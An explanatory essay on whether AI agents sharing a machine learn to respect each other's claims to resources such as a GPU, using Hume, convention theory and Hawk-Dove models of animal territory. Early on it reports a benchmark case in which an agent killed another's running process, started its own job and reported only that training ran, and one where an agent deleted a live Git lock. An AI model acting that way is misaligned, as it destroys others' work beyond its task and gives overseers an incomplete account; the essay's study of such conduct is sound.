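# Whether learning AI agents come to respect each other's claims to shared resources

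## What it means for agents to respect a claim

When several AI agents share one computer, two of them will eventually need the same part of it. Suppose the computer has a single graphics processor, the chip that does most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. Agent A has been running a job on it for an hour. Agent B now gets a task that needs the same chip, and B's account can stop any process on the machine. B can wait, ask a person, do the work more slowly without the chip, or end A's job and start its own.

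*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets up almost exactly this situation to test what agents do when another task already occupies a resource they need. One agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found a live program using the processor. It ended that program to free the memory, started its own training job and reported only that training was running.

Agent B may leave agent A's job alone for different reasons, and A's job finishes in each case. The operating system may refuse B's command to stop the job. B's instructions may tell it not to interfere with other people's work. B may have learned that A retaliates. Or B may follow a practice that has developed among the agents on that machine, in which whoever has the chip keeps it until the job is done. B benefits from this practice when the job is its own. In this report, only the last reason counts as respect for a claim. Philosophers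 have long asked whether such a practice can emerge from learning, without anyone building it in, in the case of human property, and biologists have asked the same about animal territories.

### Possession, claim and ownership

In a contest of this kind, the holder is the agent that has the resource at the start, and the challenger is the agent that wants it. Biologists call them the "owner" and the "intruder", and some computing papers call the holder the "incumbent". Either agent can escalate, meaning fight for the resource (for instance, by killing the other's process), or yield, meaning give way.

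Possession means physically or technically having the resource now. A possesses the processor because A's job occupies its memory. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume defined possession more broadly in *Of the Rules Which Determine Property* (Standard Ebooks edition), where he counted people as possessing whatever they touch and whatever they are placed to use, move, alter or destroy as they please. He acknowledged that possession, defined this way, may have no exact beginning or end. A wild boar in a snare is in the hunter's possession if it cannot escape, but "cannot" shades gradually into "probably will not". The broad definition also fits computers badly, because B has rights over every process and can alter or destroy A's job at will, so B would come close to possessing the processor already.

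A claim is a signal or record that an agent is to have a resource, whether or not the agent is using it. Ownership also places an obligation on other agents. *Property and Ownership* (Waldron and Penner, 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes property as rules governing access to and control of resources, and gives the example of a pen, which others are obliged not to take or damage without the owner's consent. Biologists use "ownership" in a weaker sense. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, Maynard Smith (1989) uses it to mean prior occupancy of a territory or other resource, without any obligation on others.

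An everyday remark about ownership can convey several things at once. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, imagine a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and is told that it must not, because the mug is Casey's. This remark contains a statement about who owns the mug, a ban on picking up that mug, and a general rule about things that belong to people. A machine could learn any one of these without the others.

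A claim to a resource can stay on record when nobody possesses the resource. A program that needs sole use of a file often creates a small lock file beside it to signal this to other programs, and deletes the lock file when it finishes. If the program crashes first, the lock file stays. Such cases are hard because programmers routinely delete leftover locks without harming anyone, but a live lock looks the same until someone checks whether the process behind it is still running. In one run that Xie and colleagues describe, an agent found a lock belonging to the version-control program Git, treated it as a leftover and deleted it while another process was still using it.

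A machine that a team has reserved and left idle also has a claim on it but no running job, but here the team still wants the claim honored. Cloud companies sell this arrangement. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) lists reserved capacity as a separate service tier from the standard one, in which customers share capacity and speed varies with load. An agent that has learned "whoever is running a job keeps the machine" will take the idle machine without breaking any rule it knows, while an agent that respects claims will leave it idle, even though this wastes machine hours. The two rules lead to the same behavior whenever a job is running, so a population could follow either for a long time before anyone could tell which.

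Some shared memory entries can be overwritten by any agent without the system raising an error. A claim to such an entry exists only if agents sign their entries or have some custom about them. An agent can't tell from its write access whether the designers meant the entry for common editing or simply never protected it. Similarly, Xie and colleagues point out that having the privileges to stop a process does not show who owns it or whether anyone has authorised its disruption.

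### Hume's convention and its modern reading

Hume argued in *Of the origin of justice and property* that people fight over external possessions because these can change hands without losing value and there are never enough of them. Nobody can take away the satisfactions of another's mind, and a robber can injure a body but gains nothing from it. Like external possessions, processor time is scarce and keeps its value when it changes hands, at least while the queue is long.

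Hume's remedy was a convention to leave everyone in peaceful enjoyment of what they have acquired. He said that this involves no promise. Promises themselves depend on conventions, so they cannot explain them. The convention rests instead on a sense of common interest. Each person benefits from leaving another's goods alone, provided the other does the same, and both know this. Hume compared them to two men rowing a boat, who row in time without having promised each other anything. The rule about possession, he wrote, "arises gradually, and acquires force by a slow progression", as people repeatedly experience the inconvenience of breaking it. On his account, property is possession that the convention has made stable, so property rights cannot explain how the convention began.

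Hume also noticed that a single act under the rule may benefit neither the person who performs it nor the public. His example is a good man who restores a great fortune to a miser. The benefit comes from the whole scheme, and each act makes sense only if the person performing it expects others to follow the rule too.

The philosopher David Lewis put this in game-theoretic terms in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), he counted a regularity as a convention only if everyone conforms to it and expects others to, they have roughly the same preferences over outcomes, each prefers that everyone conform once nearly everyone does, and another regularity could have served in the same way. All this had to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A convention in this sense is a special case of Nash equilibrium,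 a state in which no agent gains by changing only its own conduct.

Contests over possession do not quite fit Lewis's definition of convention. The economist Robert Sugden considered the rule "escalate if you hold the resource, yield if you do not", in a game where a fight destroys part of the contested resource. Two agents that follow this rule are in equilibrium, yet neither wants the other to conform, since each would prefer an opponent that always yields. Sugden, and later Peter Vanderschraaf, therefore dropped the requirement that agents prefer everyone to conform, and kept most of the rest of the definition. On their account, a convention is a regular way of settling a recurrent contest that each agent does best to follow if the others do, although another way could have worked. Tyler Burge objected to Lewis that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists.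 The definition needs to allow the same for a simple learning program that has never represented an alternative.

Agents have a norm of respecting claims when they have a convention of leaving claimed resources alone and expect one another to follow it. Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, includes such expectations in her definition of a social norm: people prefer to conform provided that enough others do and that they hold certain beliefs about what others expect. She also warns that where a norm forbids something, an observer usually sees nothing happen, which can have many causes. This warning applies to every experiment on whether agents respect claims. Margaret Gilbert made a related objection to Lewis, that rational agents could keep to a convention without regarding it as a norm or trying to enforce it.

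Markers of ownership are not enough to show respect for a claim either. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes a recent incident in which agents invented labels such as HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP to manage shared resources, but it leaves open how far the agents complied and how they responded to violations. *SCARCE* (2026), an environment in which coding agents negotiate for time on one shared machine, reserves the term "institutional behaviour" for agents that create, cite and honour rules. Creating and citing rules are easy to see in a transcript, but honouring them is harder to see because it consists largely of things an agent did not do.

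### Four conditions

It is reasonable to say that a norm of respect has emerged in a population of agents when all of these hold:

1. What an agent does depends on who holds the claim.
2. The pattern runs across the population.
3. Each agent does best to follow it if the others do.
4. It holds where taking is possible and the resource is undefended.

An agent that always yields fails the first condition, even if it looks considerate. So does an agent that does not know other agents are present. *ToolSched* (2026) describes agents that run in separate containers, which are walled-off environments on one machine, and that by default do not know of each other. When a command fails for lack of memory, such an agent may retry repeatedly and make the shortage worse. If it gives up instead, A's job survives, but the agent did not give up because of A's claim.

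The second condition excludes restraint that comes from fear of one strong agent. Suppose A kills the jobs of any agent that touches its processor. B, C and D soon learn to stay away from A's processor, but they keep taking each other's. Their restraint depends on who holds the processor, and it would end if A left. Under a norm, the agents would respect C's claim as much as A's, and they would treat a newcomer with no reputation the same way.

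An agent that obeys an instruction in its prompt (the text an operator gives a language model before it starts) is following the operator, which may not amount to respecting other agents' claims. If the prompt says "do not disturb existing jobs", the agent may comply whether or not the other agents do, and whether or not it gains by complying. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) distinguishes a prescriptive approach, in which someone defines norms and imposes them on agents from outside, from an emergent one, in which norms arise from repeated interaction. An imposed norm can become an emergent one over time. If an operator deletes the instruction after a month and the agents still leave each other's jobs alone because they now rely on each other's restraint, the instruction has led to a convention. Agents may also fail to obey an instruction. When Xie and colleagues added one sentence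 asking agents to avoid affecting existing work, interference became less common but remained widespread.

As for the fourth, a scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to processors, can make taking impossible. *LeaseGuard* (2026) proposes admission control that protects running tasks from privileged agents. *CoAgent* (2026) discusses locks that an agent keeps for its whole task, blocking every other agent that tries to use the same data. These forms of exclusion may well be better engineering, but they don't show what the agents would do without them, because an agent that lacks permission to stop a job can't choose to leave it running.

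The third and fourth conditions are in tension. In Sugden's game, yielding is the challenger's best move because the holder will fight. If the holder will not defend the resource, the challenger does better in that contest by taking it. For restraint to be the better choice in the undefended case, something outside the single contest has to support it. Other agents might penalize the taker, or one breach might weaken a practice that also benefits the taker. Alternatively, an agent may hold back because it cannot tell defended resources from undefended ones and has learned one response to both. Hume's miser is an earlier version of the same problem. A population that satisfies the third condition only while holders stand guard has a convention about possession but does not yet respect claims.

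### How the agents change their behaviour

The evidence comes from populations that evolve, from reinforcement-learning agents and from language-model agents, and "learning" means something different in each.

In an evolving population, individuals need not learn. Each one carries a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common. The standard model, called replicator dynamics, is $\dot{x}_i = x_i(\pi_i - \bar{\pi})$, where $x_i$ is the share of the population using strategy $i$, $\pi_i$ is that strategy's average payoff and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average payoff across the population. If a tenth of the agents keep off claimed processors and earn 0.2 more than the average, their share is growing at a rate of 0.02 per unit of time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics such as H. Peyton Young doubt that this model describes creatures who act on beliefs, and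 theorists have tried to derive the same equation from imitation. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) uses a version of that idea, in which agents occasionally revise their strategies and the strategies of high earners spread.

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and updates its estimate of how good that action is in that situation. In the simplest form, the new estimate is $Q + \alpha(r - Q)$, where $Q$ is the old estimate, $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is a step size. Suppose B, as challenger, starts with an estimate of zero for both escalating and yielding, and receives a reward of −5 from a fight over the processor. With a step size of 0.1, its estimate for escalating drops to −0.5, so next time it leans towards yielding. But the other agents are learning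 too, so an action that earned a high reward before may not do so again. The agent can also only base its actions on what it observes. If nothing in its input shows who got to the processor first, it cannot learn a rule about holders and will settle on some general level of aggression instead.

A language-model agent is a large language model that uses tools such as a command line, in a loop, to work towards a task. Its trained parameters ordinarily stay fixed while it works, but its context, the text it has in front of it, changes. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* describes how the context grows with instructions, the model's own outputs and the results of its tools. The language-model agents in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* therefore read descriptions of how their peers fared and respond to them, instead of copying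 strategies. What an agent learns this way is lost with the context unless it is saved to a file or used in later training. The model has also been trained on a great deal of human writing about locks, queues and other people's property, so it may leave a stranger's job alone at their first meeting, before the agents could have formed any practice of their own. *NormGym* (2026) tries to get round this by using deliberately arbitrary norms, including norms about access and about who gets a contested resource. A newcomer has to infer these norms from other agents' behaviour and from the public sanctions that follow a violation.

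## Possession as a way to settle contests

The standard model of a fight over a resource comes from biology. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed treating animal conflicts as games, with natural selection in place of the reason assumed in human game theory, as Maynard Smith later recalled. In the Hawk-Dove game, two contestants want the same resource, which is worth $V$ to whichever gets it. If a contestant loses a fight, that lowers its payoff by $C$. A Hawk always escalates. A Dove makes a show of wanting the resource but retreats as soon as the other escalates.

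Suppose two agents want the same processor. Having it now saves an agent $V = 4$ hours of work, while fighting for it and losing means redoing $C = 10$ hours of work. If both play Hawk, they fight, and each wins half the time, for an average net gain of $(V-C)/2 = -3$ hours. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the processor and gains 4 hours, while the Dove gains nothing. Two Doves settle peacefully, each getting the processor half the time and gaining 2 hours on average.

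In a population of Doves, each agent earns 2 per contest, but a single Hawk among them earns 4, so Hawks spread. They do not take over, because in a population of Hawks a Dove earns 0 while the Hawks average −3. The population settles at a mix where escalating and yielding earn the same. If opponents escalate with probability $p$, escalating earns $p(V-C)/2 + (1-p)V$ and yielding earns $(1-p)V/2$. These are equal when $p = V/C$, which is 0.4 here, and the average payoff is then 1.2. This is 0.8 less than Doves would earn among themselves, because both agents escalate in 16% of contests and each fight reduces the loser's payoff by 10.

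Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, gave the exact test. Write $E(S,T)$ for what strategy $S$ earns on average against strategy $T$. Strategy $I$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative $J$, either

$$E(I,I) > E(J,I)$$

or

$$E(I,I) = E(J,I) \ \text{ and } \ E(I,J) > E(J,J).$$

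A rare newcomer almost always meets followers of $I$, so its success depends mainly on how well it does against them. If it does exactly as well against them as they do against each other, the outcome depends on the rare contests between newcomers.

Escalating 40% of the time passes this test by a tie-break. Every strategy earns 1.2 against an opponent that escalates 40% of the time, so any newcomer ties. But a newcomer that escalates with a different probability $q$ earns $\frac{C}{2}(0.4-q)^2$ less against its own kind than the 40% strategy earns against that newcomer. For a Hawk, with $q = 1$, the shortfall is 1.8.

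### Adding holders and challengers

In this first version, agents ignore who had the processor first. In the second version, each agent knows whether it is the holder or the challenger, and it is the holder in half of its contests. Agents can now use a third strategy, called Bourgeois in the literature, which is to escalate as holder and yield as challenger. A population that follows it has the holder-wins convention. *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) gives the payoffs in general form, and the table below adds the values for $V = 4$ and $C = 10$. Each row shows a strategy's average payoff against the opponent named at the top of each column.

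| | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | $(V-C)/2 = -3$ | $V = 4$ | $3V/4 - C/4 = 0.5$ |
| Dove | $0$ | $V/2 = 2$ | $V/4 = 1$ |
| Bourgeois | $(V-C)/4 = -1.5$ | $3V/4 = 3$ | $V/2 = 2$ |

Two Bourgeois agents never fight. The holder keeps the chip, and since each agent is the holder half the time, each earns an average of 2. A lone Hawk among them earns 4 as holder, because challengers yield, and −3 as challenger, because holders fight back, for an average of 0.5. A lone Dove earns nothing as challenger. As holder it averages 2, because the challenger is also peaceful and the Dove keeps the chip half the time, so its overall average is 1. Both the Hawk and the Dove average less than 2, so the convention is evolutionarily stable.

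This result holds even when Doves cannot share for free. In a version of the game on a College of the Holy Cross course page, two Doves waste effort displaying to each other, so each earns 15 instead of the 25 that free sharing would give. Bourgeois agents still earn 25 against each other, while a lone Hawk among them earns 12.5 and a lone Dove earns 7.5.

The convention can also displace the 40% mix, though it has no advantage when it is rare. A Bourgeois agent earns 1.2, like everyone else, against opponents that ignore roles, and it earns more only when it meets another Bourgeois agent. If a tenth of the population follows the convention, its followers average 1.28, while agents that ignore roles average 1.16 because they keep fighting holders that will not back down. The advantage grows with the number of followers. The opposite rule, under which the challenger always wins, produces the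 same numbers, so the table cannot be used to explain why holders usually win instead of challengers.

### Why possession can decide the contest

In this model, holding the chip doesn't make an agent stronger or give it more to gain from the chip. Maynard Smith and Parker called such a difference an uncorrelated asymmetry: the contestants can tell their roles apart, but the roles affect neither the payoffs nor who would win a fight. The difference can still settle the contest because each agent's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. A challenger that expects the holder to fight does better by yielding (0) than by escalating (−3). A holder that expects the challenger to yield does better by standing firm (4) than by being peaceful (2), so both expectations turn out to be correct. Maynard Smith compared this to animals tossing a coin to decide the winner.

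Maynard Smith and Parker admitted that they could not give a real example of a purely arbitrary difference between contestants, since almost any actual difference has some effect on strength or value. The same is true of agents sharing a processor, where one whose job is half done loses more by stopping than a newcomer loses by waiting. They argued that a convention can settle a contest without such effects, so finding that owners are slightly stronger does not by itself explain why intruders retreat. They also assumed that both contestants know their roles for certain, and concluded that fights return when this information is imperfect.

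They found the same pattern in a contest without fighting. In a "war of attrition", both sides wait and the one that waits longer gets the resource, as when two programs keep trying to open the same file. Without the roles of holder and challenger, the stable behaviour is to give up at a random moment. On average, the contestants' combined losses from waiting then equal the value of the resource, so they gain nothing. When both know who came first, it is stable for the holder to be ready to wait longer than the resource is worth and for the challenger to leave at once. Each then gains half the value of the resource on average.

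If the theory were complete, any visible difference should settle contests as well as possession does. Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, tested this on people in a laboratory. In some groups, one player in each pair possessed the tokens at stake, either as a gift or after winning a treasure hunt or a work task. In others, players received only colour labels, assigned by luck or merit. Possession produced more coordination than colour did, and coordination was highest when the possessor had earned the tokens. Possession never led players to adopt the rule that challengers win. This is good evidence that people find possession easier to coordinate on than an arbitrary label. It is weaker evidence about how the rule starts, because adults already have a lifetime of experience with other people's property. A language model trained on human writing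 has a similar head start.

### Possession as a public signal

The holder-wins convention is also a correlated equilibrium, which the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Players receive signals from a shared source and follow a rule for how to act on each one. The rule is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by departing from it while the others follow it.

Gintis (2010), in *Social norms as choreography*, uses traffic lights to explain how possession can settle a contest. Two drivers who reach a crossing may both stop and wait for each other indefinitely. Traffic lights show "go" to one driver and "stop" to the other, and stopping is the best response to "stop" because the other driver is about to go. The lights do not change how bad a collision would be or how much either driver wants to get home. In a contest over territory, arriving first is the signal to escalate,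 and arriving second is the signal to yield.

Even without a signal, the Hawk-Dove game has two efficient equilibria, in each of which one agent escalates and the other yields. Two identical agents that meet once have no way to choose between them. Possession gives them a way, but only if both can observe it. On a shared machine, a list of running processes with their start times would be enough if both agents read it. Agents that run in separate containers and do not know of each other have no such signal.

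Gintis adds that when the source of the signals has perfect information, agents need to be willing to follow the norm only when doing so doesn't lower their payoff. This does not cover an undefended processor, since a challenger that leaves it alone gives up a payoff of at least 2.

The convention raises each agent's average payoff from $V(C-V)/2C$ to $V/2$, a gain of $V^2/2C$, or 0.8 in the example. This gain is larger when fights do less harm, but the convention is then also easier to upset, because a challenger loses less by breaking it. With $C = 5$, agents without roles escalate 80% of the time and lose most of the value of the chip in fighting. The convention raises each agent's payoff by 1.6, but a challenger that breaks it loses only 0.5 on average. With $C = 40$, a challenger that breaks it loses 18 on average, and the convention raises each agent's payoff by just 0.2, because agents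 without roles would rarely fight anyway.

### When fighting is cheap

If $C$ falls below $V$, the convention fails. With $V = 4$ as before and $C = 2$, a challenger that fights a holder earns $(4-2)/2 = 1$ on average, more than the 0 it gets by yielding. A lone Hawk in a Bourgeois population earns 2.5, while the Bourgeois agents earn 2. Escalating is also the better choice against Doves and other Hawks, so it is the best strategy whatever the others do. The population ends up all Hawk, and each agent earns 1, half of what it would earn under the convention. Fabbri and colleagues note that the game has then become a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's best move leaves both worse off.

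An agent whose account can end any process may well be in this position. It can end a rival's job with one command, and it loses nothing by doing so unless somebody retaliates or the operator penalises it. Whether $V$ is below $C$ on a given machine depends on permissions, backups and penalties, all of which an operator can change.

Holders' strength can deter challengers even when losing a fight does little harm. Suppose that holders win three fights in four, perhaps because they can lock the processor's settings. With $V = 4$ and $C = 2$, a challenger that fights expects $0.25 \times 4 - 0.75 \times 2 = -0.5$, so it does better to yield. In general, if holders win with probability $x$, challengers yield when $C/V$ is greater than $(1-x)/x$, a condition that Maynard Smith and Parker derived for contestants of unequal size. This restraint would look the same as restraint under the pure convention.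 But challengers would go back to fighting if holders lost their advantage, so their restraint is closer to fear of a defender than to respect for a claim.

### Agents that never get to hold anything

The calculations above treat $V$ and $C$ as fixed. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, objected that both depend on what the rest of the population does, and that respect for holders changes both in ways that favor fighting. Where everyone respects holders, a winner keeps its territory for a long time, so $V$ rises. $C$, the cost of losing, is the difference between an animal's prospects if it retreats and its prospects if it fights and loses. Where breeding requires a territory and vacancies are rare, an animal without one has almost no prospects if it retreats, so even dying in a fight would leave it little worse off. Its $C$ is therefore close to zero and below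 $V$, and it will fight.

Grafen called this the desperado effect. It requires that territories last for some time, that only holders reproduce, and that vacant territories are rare. It applies even when holders are better fighters, since an animal with nothing to lose will fight for even a small chance of winning. Respect can survive where these conditions are not met. The speckled wood butterfly holds patches of sunlight on the forest floor. A patch may be gone within two hours, but others appear, so a butterfly without one can expect to find one soon. Male lions may give way over a single female because there will be other females.

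The effect extends to any asymmetry that Grafen called "divisive", meaning that respect for it creates a class of individuals that, from some point in their lives, will always lose. Adult body size is divisive because the smallest animal loses every contest. A rule that older animals win is not divisive, because the young can expect to be old one day and would risk that future by fighting. A rule that younger animals win is divisive because an animal that has grown old will lose for the rest of its life.

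Suppose the scheduler always starts one agent last. By the time it gets its task, the other agents have the processor, and its deadline passes before they finish. Under the holder-wins convention it earns 0 in every contest, while the others may be earning more than 2. This inequality alone does not make it fight. If losing a fight really lowers its payoff by 10, escalating still earns −3 on average, so it does better to keep yielding.

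Whether an agent that is always last becomes a desperado depends on what the cost of losing a fight consists of. Suppose that 1 of the 10 is wasted computation and the other 9 are future turns on the machine, which the operator withdraws from agents that lose fights. The agent that is always last never gets a turn, so unlike an ordinary agent, it has no future turns to lose. Its own $C$ is therefore 1, and escalating earns it $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$ on average. Suspending it would not deter it, but a penalty that reduced its own payoff would. A queue that moves agents up the longer they wait would also help, because an agent that loses now could expect to win later, as with age in Grafen's example.

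In biology, harm from a fight matters only as a loss of future offspring, so an animal with no prospect of reproducing has little to fear. Designers of artificial agents can attach a penalty of any size to a fight. *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025) shows how such a penalty can keep one agent permanently in the losing role. Two agents were trained by deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a neural network estimates how good each action is. Each had to reach a target without hitting the other. The layout was the same for both, but one learned to go straight and the other learned to avoid it. Detours reduced the avoider's reward, but it could not gain by going straight as well, because a collision would have ended the episode with a large negative reward. This arrangement depends on which agent is which, not on possession, and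 an experiment with only two agents is limited evidence about populations.

A later model supports Grafen's general worry about inequality. In *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership* (2016), contestants are equally strong but may hold different amounts of a resource. One strategy open to them is to leave others' holdings alone but retaliate against anyone who takes theirs. This strategy is evolutionarily stable when their holdings are fairly equal and fails when one has far more than the other.

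Grafen also suggested why owners seem to win so often. An animal looking for a territory has to approach many of them to find out which are empty and which have weak owners, and it leaves most of them quickly. An observer would record a long series of intruders giving way, followed by one serious fight against the weakest owner, even if the animal had no respect for ownership. Similarly, a log of agents that check a busy processor and move on would not show whether they respect ownership.

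### Letting the stakes follow from the strategies

Kokko and colleagues accepted that $V$ and $C$ depend on behaviour, and built a model that calculates them. They also pointed out a gap in Grafen's argument. Desperation raises the stakes for a holder about to lose its territory just as it does for a challenger hoping to win one, so desperation alone is no reason to expect the two to behave differently.

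The modelled population consists of territory owners, which breed, and "floaters", which do not. Each owner produces one offspring per unit of time, and the young start out as floaters. Floaters visit occupied territories at a fixed rate and may also move into territories whose owners have died. Owners escalate with probability $x$ and floaters with probability $y$. Both sides are equally likely to win a fight, and the loser dies with probability $\delta$. The number of floaters and the wait for a vacancy follow from how often owners and floaters fight, so the modellers do not have to assume them.

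For owners that always defend and floaters that never challenge, the model has a simple condition. Let $\mu$ be the rate at which owners die of other causes. Complete respect is stable if

$$\mu > \frac{1}{1+\delta}.$$

This is the old condition $V < C$ in a new form. If an owner's prospects are $w_T$ and a floater's are $w_F$, a floater that wins a fight gains $V = w_T - w_F$, and one that loses gives up $C = \delta w_F$ on average. When nobody challenges, each territory produces one newcomer per unit of time and falls vacant at rate $\mu$, so a share $\mu$ of newcomers eventually get a territory by waiting, and $w_F = \mu w_T$. Substituting these into $V < C$ gives the condition above. If every fight kills the loser, floaters respect owners completely when more than half of them can expect a territory by waiting. If only one loser in ten dies, that share must exceed about 91%. Grafen's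 desperado is the case in which $\mu$ is close to zero.

When the condition fails, floaters may still fight only some of the time. As more of them fight, more of them die, so the survivors face fewer rivals for each vacancy and waiting becomes a better option. Owners become more willing to defend, because a territory is worth more when fewer floaters challenge for it. The population can settle at partial respect, where owners always defend and floaters sometimes challenge them. In one case that Kokko and colleagues plot, owners and floaters both die at a rate of 0.5, floaters visit ten territories per unit of time, and half of all losers die. Under their formula, floaters then challenge in one encounter in ten. When only one loser in ten dies, a population that starts out always fighting continues to do so.

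Kokko and colleagues ran the model with 1,000 random sets of parameters, starting each run from universal fighting. Complete or partial respect for owners evolved in 592 runs, universal fighting persisted in 398, and challengers always won in the other 10. The runs show that respect can evolve when owners have no advantage in strength. They also show that Grafen's desperadoes are a common outcome in the model, arising where floaters die young and rarely come across a territory. The proportions depend on the ranges from which the parameters were drawn, so they do not measure how common respect is in nature.

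Differences in strength affected how much floaters respected ownership more than the kind of respect they showed. In one comparison, floaters challenged owners in about 40% of encounters when all animals were equally strong, but in about 23% when half of newborns were strong and the stronger animal always won. Strong animals had come to make up 94% of owners but 48% of floaters, so a floater had good reason to expect to lose.

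The feedback that restrains floaters works because losing a fight can remove them permanently. A software agent that loses a contest can usually restart and try again, so its $\delta$ is near zero. Its fights do not shorten the queue, so agents would completely respect possession only if almost every waiting agent eventually got the processor. An operator could guarantee this with a queue that eventually serves everyone, or could penalize the loser of a fight in some other way, for example by charging it for the computation it wasted.

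## Why the holder should win rather than the challenger

The holder-wins convention prevents fights because exactly one of the two agents escalates in every contest. The challenger-wins convention, called anti-Bourgeois, prevents them equally well. Under it, an agent yields when it holds the resource and escalates when another agent holds it. Maynard Smith and Parker called the challenger-wins rule "paradoxical" and the holder-wins rule "commonsense".

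If the challenger won instead, agent A would hand over the shared processor as soon as agent B arrived, and B would keep it until another agent arrived. With $V = 4$ and $C = 10$ as before, each agent gets 4 hours as challenger and nothing as holder. The average is 2, the same as under the holder-wins convention, and a lone Hawk or Dove again earns less. Kokko and colleagues point out that each rule is evolutionarily stable exactly when the other is.

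Followers of the two rules do badly when they meet. If the holder-wins follower has the chip and the challenger-wins follower wants it, both escalate, and if their roles are reversed, both yield. In Fabbri and colleagues' payoff table, each earns an average of $V/2 - C/4$, which is −0.5 here. Let $\beta$ be the share of the population that follows holder-wins, with everyone else following challenger-wins. Holder-wins followers earn $2\beta - 0.5(1-\beta)$ on average, and challenger-wins followers earn $2(1-\beta) - 0.5\beta$. These are equal at $\beta = 0.5$, so whichever rule has the majority spreads until everyone follows it. The basic model therefore explains why agents that can tell their roles apart stop fighting, but not why the holder should be the one that wins.

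In nature, the holder nearly always wins. Kokko and colleagues knew of only two species in which intruders systematically attack and residents retreat: a social spider and the goldeye, a fish observed in captivity. They noted that later work casts doubt on the spider example. Biologists have proposed several explanations for why the holder wins, but each relies on an assumption that may not hold for software.

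### Meeting the same agent again

Maynard Smith argued that letting the challenger win would lead to an "infinite regress". An animal that takes a territory becomes its holder, so it must give the territory up to the next intruder. If all animals followed this rule, they would always be moving and would have no time to breed.

Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2014), in *Bourgeois versus anti-Bourgeois*, tested this infinite-regress argument with a repeated Hawk-Dove game. After each round, the same two individuals meet again with a fixed probability $w$, so they meet $1/(1-w)$ times on average. The resource yields its value either after every round or only at the end. Losing a fight reduces an individual's payoff, as does taking or giving up ownership. They found that holder-wins can become the only stable convention when $w$ exceeds thresholds set by the payoff lost in taking and giving up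 ownership. But they concluded that infinite regress is "no panacea", because when losing a fight reduces payoffs only slightly, repetition can make challenger-wins stable where everyone would otherwise fight.

A simplified version of the game shows how both results can arise. Suppose that the 4 hours go only to the agent that has the processor when the series of meetings ends, because a job is useless until it finishes. Let taking the chip cost $a$ and giving it up cost $b$. In a challenger-wins population, an agent that takes the chip keeps it with probability $1-w$ and otherwise has to hand it back at the next meeting. Taking it is worthwhile only if

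$$(1-w)V > a + wb.$$

If loading a job and clearing it away each take half an hour, the condition fails once $w$ exceeds about 0.78, or 4.5 meetings on average. A challenger then does better to leave the chip alone even when the holder would give it up, so challenger-wins is no longer stable, though holder-wins still is. If handovers take no time, the condition holds for every $w$ below 1. Passing the chip back and forth does no harm in itself, so the regress argument depends on the time lost in each handover.

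Now suppose that the chip is worth 4 hours in every round, a handover uses up none, and losing a fight takes away only 3. In a single contest everyone would fight, since $C$ is below $V$. With $w = 0.5$, however, a holder that yields gets nothing now but will be the challenger if the two meet again. It expects a total of 2.67 hours, compared with 2.5 if it fights once and then returns to the rule, so challenger-wins is stable. Holder-wins is not stable here, because a challenger that wins one fight keeps the chip from then on. That is worth 8 hours on average, far more than the 3 it would lose in a defeat. Even with $C = 10$, holder-wins fails in this version once $w$ exceeds 0.6. Grafen described this effect, in which respect for holders raises $V$.

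Infinite regress therefore favors holders when work is useful only once finished and interruptions do a lot of harm. A long training run that saves no checkpoints fits this description. Agents that take the processor for short, independent requests are closer to the second case, where repeated meetings favor challengers.

Kokko and colleagues objected that Mesterton-Gibbons's 1992 model of repeated contests assumed that owners win more than half of their fights. Their own population model does not make that assumption but still includes the regress, since owners breed only until someone displaces them. In that model, the paradoxical rule that the challenger wins was stable wherever complete respect for owners was stable.

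The two rules differed in how easily a population could reach them from universal fighting. In the ten runs out of 1,000 that ended at challenger-wins, owners died of causes other than fighting at an average of 44 times the rate of floaters. An owner that steps down under such conditions gives up little, because it would soon have died anyway and will probably live longer as a floater. Kokko and colleagues considered this pattern of mortality extremely unlikely in nature. Their explanation also depends on where the population starts, since a population that already follows challenger-wins has no reason to leave it.

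### When the holder has more to lose

Handing over a resource can waste work even if the two agents never meet again. Suppose that A's job is half finished with no progress saved, so giving up the processor wastes 2 hours of work, and that the 10 hours A would lose in a failed fight already include those 2. Followers of challenger-wins then average 1 against each other instead of 2, while followers of holder-wins still average 2 because their jobs run to the end. Holder-wins now spreads once more than a third of the population follows it, instead of more than half.

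Losing 2 hours in a handover makes challenger-wins less attractive but does not rule it out. Against a challenger that will escalate, A loses 2 hours by yielding and an average of 3 by fighting, so it still yields. If the unfinished job is worth more than 3 hours, A does better to fight, and challenger-wins is no longer stable. In general, this happens when the holder would lose more than $(C-V)/2$ in a peaceful handover. Programs that regularly save their progress can stop and resume with little waste, which removes most of this advantage for holders.

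The holder may also value the resource more than the challenger does, and Fabbri and colleagues review several reasons why. For example, an animal that settles in a territory has to learn where the food is and come to terms with its neighbours. If it is driven out, it must do this again elsewhere, while an intruder has to do it whether it wins this territory or another. An agent that has downloaded its data and configured a machine is in a similar position.

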